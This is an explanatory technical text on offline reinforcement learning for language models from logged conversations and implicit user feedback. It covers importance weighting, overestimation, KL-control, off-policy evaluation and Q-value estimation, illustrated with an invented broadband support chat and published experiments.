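# Offline reinforcement learning for language models from logged conversations and implicit feedback

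## What a conversation log contains and what can be learned from it

Offline reinforcement learning methods improve a decision-making system using records of past decisions, without letting the system try anything new while it learns. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the records are conversations that show what people asked, what the model replied, and sometimes how people reacted.

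In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more probable. It usually repeats this many thousands of times, collecting new rewards each time. A chatbot that learned this way would have to try out responses on its users during training. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns from a *log*, a stored record of users' conversations with a deployed model and any reactions the users gave.

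### An invented support chat

A customer of a made-up broadband company opens the support chat and writes that her connection drops every evening. The chatbot advises her to restart the router. She presses the thumbs-down button and writes that she has already restarted it three times this week. The chatbot sends a long reply about Wi-Fi channels, so she presses "regenerate" and gets a shorter version with numbered steps. She tries the steps and writes back that the menu they name does not exist on her router, which is the older model and has the channel setting on another page. The chatbot gives her the right path. Her fourth message asks whether the new channel will also stop the drop-outs on her desktop computer, which is connected to the router by cable. The chatbot answers yes, and she writes nothing more.

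The thumbs-down is *explicit feedback*, because she pressed the button to rate a reply. The regeneration, the correction and the departure are *implicit feedback*, behaviour with another purpose that somebody later interprets as a judgement. She regenerated because she wanted a shorter text, and she corrected the chatbot because she wanted the right menu. We can't tell why she left. The connection may have held, or she may have given up and telephoned. The last answer was also false, since a Wi-Fi channel doesn't affect a computer that uses a cable, but nothing in the log marks the mistake.

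Most real logs contain less than this one. The best-known public log is *WildChat*, presented in a 2024 paper of the same name. It holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people let the researchers publish in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. It also includes each user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address. A later release runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses the hashed addresses to link conversations that may come from the same person, so it treats its findings about individual users with caution.

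A researcher using WildChat has to look for a user's reaction to a reply in the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort these reactions into praise, which is rare, and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it (as in the customer's third message), and asking for something the reply left out.

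Often the user never sends a second message. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and in 63% of them the user wrote only once. The model found some failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of it, and the most common pattern was the "walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. The failure labels are a model's judgements about chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and after a single message a walkaway looks much like a satisfied exit. Still, when Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign from the user was never below 50%.

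Buttons do not fill the gap. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart emoji. (They class the heart as an implicit signal, though a user who adds one is surely rating the reply.)

### The conversation as a decision problem

To learn from a log, a training program needs a record of the situation, what the model did, and how well it turned out. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) gives a formulation that fits a support chat closely. In this formulation, $x_t$ is the user's input at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the model's reply. The *state* is the whole conversation so far, $s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t)$, and the *action* is the reply $a_t$. The user then responds, which creates the next state, and the program computes a reward $r_t$ from the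 response.

An action can also be a single *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Language models write one token at a time, and Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) treat each token as an action in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. A reply of 200 tokens is then 200 decisions. After each of the first 199, the new state is the old text plus one token, and the user can reply only after the last. Treating tokens as actions requires many more decisions than treating whole replies as actions, but each decision is a choice from the model's limited vocabulary rather than from a practically endless set of possible replies.

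Neither version captures the full situation. Levine points out in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that much of the true state of a conversation is in the participants' heads. The log does not include the customer's mood or whether she was near the router.

Nor does the log contain rewards. Somebody has to decide what each reaction is worth. Suppose the company scores a thumbs-down as −1, a regeneration or a correction as −0.5, and a message that simply carries on as 0. The chat has five replies, counting the one she discarded, and they earn −1, −0.5, −0.5, 0 and some number $d$ for the silent departure. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step it lies in the future, and the discounted sum is the *return*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the first reply onward is

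$$-1 + 0.9(-0.5) + 0.81(-0.5) + 0.729(0) + 0.656\,d \approx -1.86 + 0.66\,d.$$

The return for the fourth reply, which gave the correct menu path, is just $0.9\,d$. The reply scores 0.9 if the company treats silence as success and sets $d = 1$, or −0.9 if it treats silence as giving up and sets $d = -1$. Whether training makes the reply more or less probable therefore depends on the company's guess about why one person stopped typing.

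A handful of terms recur in everything that follows.

| Term | In words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far | $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Logging policy | The policy that wrote the replies in the log, often an older or different model | $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ |
| Reward model | A second model that predicts the reward a reply would receive | $\hat r(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ |
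| Q-value | The total future reward to expect after a given reply or token, if policy $\pi$ makes every choice from then on | $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\right]$ |
| State value | The total future reward to expect from a point in the conversation, before the next choice | $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[Q^\pi(s,a)]$ |
| KL penalty | A cost on moving the new policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model | $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))$ |

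A reward model and a Q-value are easy to confuse because a program can fit both by predicting a number from a conversation and a reply, but their training targets differ. For the fourth reply in the support chat, a reward model would train towards 0, the immediate reward. A model of the logging policy's Q-value would train towards $0.9\,d$, which includes what happened afterwards.

The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A reply that is ten times as probable under the new policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, and the KL penalty is the average of these per-reply penalties over the replies the new policy generates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it at OpenAI partly to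 keep the text coherent and partly because a reward model's scores are reliable only for replies like those it was trained on.

### Learning with and without new conversations

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. In *online* learning, the current policy gathers its own data. For example, a partly trained chatbot answers customers, and the next version learns from their reactions. *Off-policy* learning can also use data from other policies, such as last month's chatbot, but it commonly keeps collecting more. *Offline* learning uses only existing data, such as last month's log, and the new policy doesn't interact with customers until training has ended.

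Offline training involves no new conversations with people, but it can still use newly generated text. For example, a program can fit a reward model to the log, have the new policy write thousands of candidate replies, and score them all without showing any to users. The literature on human feedback uses "offline" in much the same way. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls learning offline when the human preferences come from a fixed collection, and online when people keep supplying more.

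Training on a fixed collection sometimes produces a worse model than training with ongoing collection. Ziegler and colleagues had paid labellers judge models trained both ways. For summaries of Reddit posts, the labellers preferred the model with ongoing collection 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a given style, the two did about equally well. A fixed collection would be expected to do worse because a log records only what happened after the replies that were actually sent. The gap between those replies and the ones a new policy would write is called *distribution shift*, and it is the central technical difficulty of the field.

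Companies often use a mix of offline and online training. Jiang and colleagues describe a "batch online" routine in which a company deploys a policy, records conversations for days or weeks, retrains on that batch, and deploys again. Each round of training is offline, but the next round uses conversations recorded with the new policy. They tested their method on negotiations between two language models, so the results concern simulated partners rather than customers.

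### One reply or the whole conversation

The simplest way to use a log is to score each reply on its own, treating the conversation so far as a fixed prompt. Researchers call this setting a *contextual bandit*. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is the usual setting for training on human feedback, and it normally involves no discounting because there are no later turns to discount. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common practice of fitting longer conversations into this setting by putting all the earlier turns in the prompt and training only on the final reply.

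In the many-step view, a reply's value depends on where the conversation goes. Suppose the chatbot had first asked the customer which router she owned. The question would have earned no immediate reward and might have irritated her, but it would have spared her the wrong menu two replies later. A Q-value for the question can include that later benefit, which a one-step reward cannot. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) likewise argues for feedback on whole conversations because the effect of a single reply may not show until later.

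Levine's essay extends the idea with another tech support example. One human expert is good at calming angry customers but weak on the technology, and another is the reverse. Imitating the best conversations would at most copy each expert where that expert did well. A many-step method could learn from one set of chats that a friendly opening improves people's mood, learn from another that people in a good mood sit through long repairs, and combine the two into a conversation that neither expert ever had. The essay offers this as an illustration of what is possible in principle.

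Judging replies by what happens later in the conversation is also difficult. If the support chat ended well, it is unclear which of the five replies deserves the credit. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, assign a single reward for the whole conversation equally to every action in it. They also note that a chatbot rewarded only for the quality of its final answer could keep asking clarifying questions forever, since each answer helps a little. Multiplying the reward by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ questions makes each question lower the reward.

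Snell and colleagues use "single-step" for methods that estimate the value of the logging policy's choices and then improve on that policy once. Such a method can still account for outcomes through the end of the conversation. The chapters below use "one-step" and "many-step" differently, to describe how far ahead the reward extends.

### How a log differs from paid comparisons

Most well-known chatbots have learned from people whom a company paid to compare replies, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The classic account is by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, gave them written instructions, and showed them between four and nine replies to the same prompt to put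 in order. Nine replies yield 36 pairs. For each pair, a reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred reply $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Even under these conditions the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

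That formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so anything that affects both equally cancels out, such as a hard question, an impatient reader or a bad day. A thumbs-down on a single reply can reflect any of these. The broadband customer had just lost her connection again and might have given a thumbs-down to almost any first reply. A log also usually holds only one reply per prompt. Her regeneration comes closest to a comparison because it left two replies to the same message, but she requested the second before she had seen it.

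Annotators label every reply they are shown, but users label almost none, so researchers have to decide how to treat the unlabeled replies. Han and colleagues count every reply without a heart as a 0, which puts a reply that a user found adequate in the same class as one the user hated.

The rater is also different. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. The customer knows what she wanted, but she has no instructions or training, and she cannot tell that the answer about her desktop computer is wrong.

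Despite these defects, logs are appealing, partly because there are so many of them. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, and Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If one message in a thousand drew a reaction, that would make 2.6 million labels a day. Logs also record users' actual tasks in their own words, whereas annotators often work on prompts written for the purpose. Offline training also avoids exposing users to half-trained models. Levine and colleagues observe that practice conversations with live people may be prohibitively expensive at the scale a good conversational system needs. A support chatbot that learned by trial and error would also make mistakes with customers who needed help.

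Even a very large log has two problems. First, users who press feedback buttons may differ from those who don't, so a model trained on their reactions may learn the tastes of a minority. Second, users may approve of replies that don't help them. If the customer had given the last reply a thumbs-up because she was pleased to hear that one change would fix both her machines, the false answer would have been logged as the best reply in the conversation.

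## Why a log cannot show how an untried reply would have fared

A broadband customer gave a thumbs-down when a chatbot told her to restart her router. If the chatbot had asked which router she owned, she might have answered, or she might have closed the window. The log can't show which she would have done, because it records only her reaction to the reply she saw.

To put the problem exactly, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward that reply $a$ would earn in state $s$. The log is a list of triples $(s_i, a_i, r_i)$, in which the logging policy $\pi_0$ chose $a_i$ and the user's reaction supplied $r_i = r(s_i, a_i)$. A company considering a new policy $\pi$ wants to know its average reward,

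$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\Big].$$

The sum runs over every reply the new policy might write, but the log contains only one term for each conversation. The missing terms are *counterfactuals*, the results that unsent replies would have had.

### Reweighting the log

There is a way round the gap if the old chatbot chose its replies partly at random. Customers with similar problems then received different replies, and the log contains some reactions to each. Multiplying and dividing by the old probabilities gives

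$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies that the logging policy wrote, so the log can estimate it:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The ratio $w_i$ is an *importance weight*, and the probability underneath is the reply's *propensity*. (Researchers use the same word for the chance that a user rates a reply at all, which is a separate problem for a later chapter.)

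Suppose the old chatbot opened 900 of 1,000 similar chats with the advice to restart and 100 with the question about the router, choosing at random. Chats that began with the advice averaged −0.6, and those that began with the question averaged −0.2. The new policy would ask the question half the time and give the advice the other half. Each chat that began with the advice therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each that began with the question gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is −0.4, which is correct for the new policy, while the plain average of the log is −0.56. The method is right on average as long as the old chatbot had some chance of writing every reply the new policy might write.

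With only two possible openings, this works well. But the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product as well:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})}.$$

If the new policy makes every token of a 200-token reply 1.05 times as probable as before, the reply's weight is $1.05^{200}$, about 17,000. If it makes every token of another reply of the same length 0.95 times as probable, that reply's weight is about 0.000035. The first reply then counts almost 500 million times as much as the second, although the old and new policies differ by only 5% on each token. A common measure of this imbalance is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For a log of 10,000 replies in which one has a weight of 17,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is about 2.5.

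In practice, some tokens' ratios are above 1 and others are below, so they partly cancel. Under the logging policy, each token's ratio averages exactly 1. If the ratios were independent and each had variance $\delta$, the weight over $T$ tokens would have variance $(1+\delta)^T - 1$. Over 200 tokens, ratios that typically differ from 1 by 5% would give a variance of about 0.65, which is manageable, but ratios that typically differ by 30% would give about 30 million. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated data, calls the plain method impractical because of this exponential growth.

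Current training methods modify the weights to keep them from becoming extreme. One that *VESPO* describes takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which turns the 17,000 back into 1.05. Another weights each token by its own ratio alone. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this keeps the variance low but drops the correction for all the earlier tokens. The paper instead proposes multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token and leaving out the later ones. This keeps the correction for the earlier text exact and has less variance than the full product, though the weights for late tokens in a long reply are still products of many ratios. All these methods are easiest to justify when a slightly older version of the same model wrote the data, and last year's chatbot differs much more from the model being trained.

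### When the log has no usable probabilities

Importance weighting needs the propensity of every logged reply, meaning the probability the old model gave it, and a log that stores only text doesn't include this. A company that kept the old model can recompute the probabilities by running it over the logged replies, but this is unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried it with a logging policy and a clone of that policy. Every weight should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100% of the log, but they got 26%.

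Often there was no randomness in the first place. Commercial translation services avoid risk by sending only the most probable translation, and Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, asked whether anyone could learn from such a log. The translation that went out has a propensity of 1 and every alternative has a propensity of 0, so no weight can recover reactions to the alternatives. All that remains of the estimate is

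$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\, \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Suppose a training program maximises the sum of each logged translation's reward times its probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it can do this by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the logged translations prevents this, because making a bad translation more probable then reduces the weight on good ones. But the program can still put all the weight on the few best-rated translations and neglect every other input. So Lawrence and colleagues also added a reward model, which scores translations that aren't in the log.

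Learning from a log with no randomness worked when the feedback was simulated. The "user rating" was a BLEU score, which measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. On transcribed TED talks, learning from this log added 2.02 points to a starting score of 22.76, compared with 2.09 for learning from randomly chosen translations. Lawrence and colleagues think the variety of the input made up for the lack of random exploration, because the same phrase occurs in many sentences and is translated differently depending on the words around it. A chat log has that kind of variety too, but it won't help with a whole approach that the chatbot never took, such as opening with a question.

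Real ratings were a harder test. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish. The starting model scored 28.38 BLEU. Training on the ratings with the formula above gave 28.19, and so did training on the same translations with the ratings randomised. This was probably due more to the ratings than to the formula, since on a sample of 1,000 titles they had no correlation with the ratings of bilingual experts, who didn't agree much with one another either.

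Search behaviour was more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues based the reward on how well the title's words matched the search. A program can compute that reward for any translation, including one no customer saw, so the log doesn't need to show how customers would have reacted to it. The measure of matching rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for models trained on the logged translations without this reward. Thumbs-up feedback can't be extended to unseen replies in this way, because nobody can work out from the text alone whether a customer would have pressed the button.

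### Overestimation and its two remedies

A reward model estimates the missing reactions, and a learner that searches for the highest estimate will find replies that the model overrates. In the eBay study, training with a reward model fitted to the star ratings raised the predicted rating by about 1.5 points, from 53.93, but the BLEU score did not change. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

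A learner that picks the reply with the highest predicted reward will tend to pick one whose reward is overestimated, even if the reward model is unbiased. If ten replies are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten predictions will be too high by 1.54 on average. With 1,000 replies, the average overestimate rises to 3.24.

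Learning the value of whole conversations makes this worse. *Q-learning*, the classic method for estimating Q-values, trains each estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

The training target for each token includes the maximum estimated value among possible next tokens, so if the program overrates one token, it can also overrate the tokens before it. A chatbot that was still talking to people would try the overrated reply, get a bad reaction and lower its estimate. A program learning from a fixed log can't try the reply, so it never gets the reaction that would correct the error.

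Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sum up the usual countermeasures as changing the value estimates or constraining the policy. Changing the estimates generally means *pessimism*: the learner uses the low end of what a reply might be worth, so a reply with little evidence behind it scores badly. Suppose the question about the router has a predicted reward of 0.3, give or take 0.5, and the restart advice has 0, give or take 0.1. A pessimistic learner compares −0.2 with −0.1 and keeps telling people to restart. This protects customers from a reply that only looks good, but a better reply can lose because the old chatbot seldom used it. Pessimism also depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, which neural networks often get wrong.

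Constraining the policy usually means the KL penalty. The policy that maximises predicted reward minus the penalty has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\hat r(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

so the reference model's habits act as a starting handicap. If the reference model writes one reply a million times less often than another, the rarer reply needs a lead of $\beta \ln 10^6$, about $13.8\beta$, in predicted reward to draw level. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 1.4, more than the difference between a thumbs-down at −1 and an ordinary reply at 0. The cost is that a policy tied to a mediocre model stays fairly mediocre. Staying close to the reference model is also different from staying close to the log. If a newer model serves as the reference, the penalty keeps the text fluent, but the log may contain no reactions to text of that kind.

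### The experiments of Jaques and colleagues

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) combined both remedies in a chatbot and then had people talk to it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with a larger log. They believed they were the first to train dialogue models on real human conversations with offline reinforcement learning.

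The group, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained more than 40 small chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations and put them on a website where people could type whatever they liked. The 2019 log had 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The 2020 log had 45,179, after the researchers removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid input. The 2020 paper describes the people who supplied the conversations and ratings as online task workers in the United States, so they were not customers who needed something.

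Users could vote a reply up or down, but they seldom did, so most of the rewards came from the text. A program trained to predict the emojis in tweets scored the sentiment of the user's next message. Other rewards were based on laughter ("ha", "lol"), the number of words the user typed, the length of the conversation, and how closely the reply's meaning matched the user's message. The chatbot also earned half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, regardless of how the user responded. In 2020 the researchers computed about 30 candidate rewards and kept the eight that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones, so they dropped conversation length.

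The learning method was Q-learning with each token as an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. The estimate for a reply's last token looked ahead past the user's answer to the start of the chatbot's next reply, so rewards could in principle flow back across turns. (Not far, though: the 2020 discount factor was 0.5, and at that rate a reward ten tokens away counts for a thousandth of its value.) Jaques and colleagues called their main addition *KL-control*. At every token, the program maximised

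$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $p$ is the pre-trained language model and $c$ sets how much the reward counts. The middle term favours tokens that are probable under the pre-trained model. The last favours variety, because without it such chatbots tend to collapse into a few stock phrases.

To make the Q-value estimates pessimistic, they used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a neural network. They computed each future Q-value several times (five in 2020), with different parts switched off each time, and kept the lowest. One version, $\Psi$-learning, also replaced the maximum in the training target with a softer function, $\log \sum_{a'} \exp(\cdot)$, which reduces the distortion from a single overrated token.

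They compared these chatbots with plain Q-learning on the log and with batch-constrained Q-learning, an existing offline method that draws candidates from the pre-trained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. In 2019, 90 crowd workers gave 718 ratings after at least three turns with each chatbot. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns. Each rating scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, and the table gives the sum of the five scores. The last column shows, in standard deviations from the mean, how strongly users reacted in the ways the rewards were meant to encourage.

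| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 models | Total rating, 2020 models | Users' reactions, 2020 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout pessimism | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
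| KL-control with $\Psi$-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

KL-control beat the other offline methods both times by statistically significant margins. Pessimism on its own made little difference. Plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

But the top row matters most, and it isn't in the 2019 paper. Jaques and colleagues mentioned only in a footnote that their chatbots drew better reactions than the pre-trained model without getting better quality ratings. The pre-trained model's total of 18.59 appears in an appendix to the 2020 paper, next to the same totals for the other chatbots as in 2019. Every chatbot that learned from the log had a lower total than the model it started from. The 2020 chatbot with $\Psi$-learning drew the most positive reactions of all, but its total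 was almost five points below the starting model's. The rewards went up, as intended, but people liked the conversations less. The biggest loss was in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log had narrowed the chatbots to a few kinds of conversation that had once earned high rewards.

Both papers also claim that training on implicit signals works better than training on votes. In 2019, a chatbot trained only on the user's sentiment had a total rating of 15.40, against 13.00 for one trained only on votes. In 2020 the totals were 14.40 and 14.53, so the advantage disappeared. The best single reward that year was for avoiding repetition (15.48), which doesn't depend on the user's reaction. The margins of error were around two points, so none of these rankings is reliable. The experiments do support the claim that KL-control limits the harm of training on a log, but they don't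 show that the training improved the chatbot.

The 2020 chatbots had 76.6 million parameters and discarded everything before the last five utterances. Today's models are vastly larger and start from far better text. The KL penalty has since become a routine part of training on human feedback. Implicit Q-learning, which has its own chapter, avoids taking a maximum over replies that aren't in the log. Some newer work drops Q-values entirely. For example, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) turns the problem into imitation that gives more weight to better-rewarded conversations. That paper is weaker than Jaques and colleagues' work in one respect, because only AI models judged its results.

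### Estimating a policy's value before release

A company would like to know from its old log whether a new policy is worth releasing. The *doubly robust* estimate uses a reward model for the replies the new policy would write and corrects it with importance weights where the log has a real reaction:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\, \hat r(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

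The doubly robust estimator is correct on average if either the reward model or the propensities are correct, but its importance weights still add variance. Lawrence and colleagues tested two versions of it, along with plain importance weighting, on 10,000 translations sampled at random so that the true propensities were known. The estimates missed the true BLEU score by 0.95 to 7.98 points. By comparison, the starting system and the best one they could build with human translations were only about 3 points apart.

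Landesberg and Narayan compared five chatbot policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. Importance weighting ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothing out the extreme weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but raised accuracy only to 47%. The remaining problem was coverage, because the logging policy had too rarely written the kind of reply typical of the new policies. Weighting cannot supply scores for replies missing from the log.

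Landesberg and Narayan succeeded instead by having each new policy write fresh replies and scoring those with a cheaper AI judge, which they had calibrated on a small sample of GPT-5's scores. This method got 94% of the pairs right. The study is good evidence against relying on reweighted logs for long replies, but weaker evidence about users, because it used GPT-5 in place of people throughout.

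*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared its estimates with people's scores for whole conversations. Its method, ENIGMA, doesn't need propensities, the probabilities with which the logged system chose its replies. It learns how much more or less often an exchange would occur under the new policy than in the log, and weights the ratings by that ratio. Twenty people held 100 conversations with each of 24 flight-booking chatbots and scored them. ENIGMA then estimated each chatbot's score from the conversations of the other 23, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the people's scores. For 29 small-talk chatbots, the correlation was 0.97.

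Those chatbots were similar to one another, however. Jiang, Dai and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, because no offline estimate can work when the new policy's replies differ too much from those in the log. When they removed the conversations of the chatbots most similar to the one under test, the correlation for small talk fell to 0.65. A company that replaces its chatbot with a new kind of model is in a similar position, or a worse one.

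Lubis and colleagues fitted Q-values to a collection of conversations in which a person had played the booking assistant, and used them to score four automated systems. Paid users then held 400 conversations with each system. The Q-values had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' success rates, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate that strongly about one time in four. The Q-values also ranged only from 49 to 52.5, while the success rates ranged from 55% to 91%. Success rates with a simulated user matched the real ones much better, with a correlation of 0.99.

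Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) take simulation further in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They use a log to train a simulator of an AI agent's surroundings, such as an online shop. The agent acts and the simulator produces what the agent would see next, until the task ends. They report accurate rankings of agents on several benchmarks. But a customer whose connection has just dropped again is harder to predict than a web shop, which returns much the same page to everyone who clicks the same button. For chatbots, the surest check on an offline estimate is still to release the policy to some users and count their reactions, as Han and colleagues did at Meta (see the chapter on reactions).

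## Estimating the long-run value of a reply from logged dialogue

Suppose a software company's chatbot often hears from users whose program crashes when they open a file. It usually tells them to reinstall, and 40% of them give that reply a thumbs-up. Sometimes it instead asks which version they have. Nobody gives the question a thumbs-up, but the user's answer gives the chatbot a chance to help. In 10% of these conversations, the chatbot then sends a fix for that version and gets a thumbs-up, while in the rest it sends generic advice and gets no feedback.

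If a thumbs-up is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and later rewards are not discounted, then "reinstall" has a Q-value of 0.4. The value of the question depends on what the chatbot does with the answer.

### Averaging over the log or assuming the best

The simplest approach is to add up the rewards that followed each logged reply and train a network to predict the total. Researchers call these predictions *Monte Carlo* values. If $G_t$ is the return from turn $t$ onward, the loss, as given in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is

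$$L_{\mathrm{MC}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t,G_t)\sim D}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the log. A network that minimises squared errors learns averages, so the question gets a value of 0.1 and the chatbot keeps telling people to reinstall. That value is correct for a chatbot that will go on sending generic advice nine times out of ten. But a new chatbot could send the fix every time.

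The *Bellman update* takes this into account by moving each Q-value to the Q-learning target from the previous chapter, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next reply. This carries values backwards from the end of a conversation. The fix gets a value of 1 and the generic advice gets 0, so the question gets its own reward of 0 plus the larger of those two values, for a total of 1. Monte Carlo values estimate how the conversation will turn out if the old chatbot writes the later replies, while the Bellman update estimates how it will turn out if the new chatbot chooses the best reply each time.

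The evidence for the fix can even come from conversations in which users gave their version number without being asked. The learner can then join the opening of one conversation to the ending of another, as in Levine's tech support example. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it is the main theoretical reason to prefer Bellman updates to imitation.

No program can find the maximum by scoring every possible reply, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ replies of 20 tokens. Nearly all of these replies are also missing from the log, which can lead to the overestimation described in the previous chapter.

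### Scoring a handful of proposals

One solution is to have a language model suggest a few sensible replies and take the maximum over those. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, did this for a chatbot that sells second-hand goods. Their training target is

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N \sim \mu}\Big[\max_i \bar Q(s',a_i)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mu$ is a language model fine-tuned on the log and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, which keeps the target from moving too fast. They used five proposals. In the bug-report example, a model that imitates the log would include the fix among five proposals 41% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. The question's value would then be about 0.41, barely above that of "reinstall". With 20 proposals it would be 0.88. So the number of proposals controls how far the learner can depart from the log's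 habits.

CHAI's log came from paid participants who played buyer and seller for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward for a sale was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, and a rejected offer incurred a penalty of 20. To write each message, the chatbot combined five proposed texts with five proposed prices and scored all 25 combinations. It then drew one at random, favouring high scores, because always choosing the top score had made the conversations monotonous.

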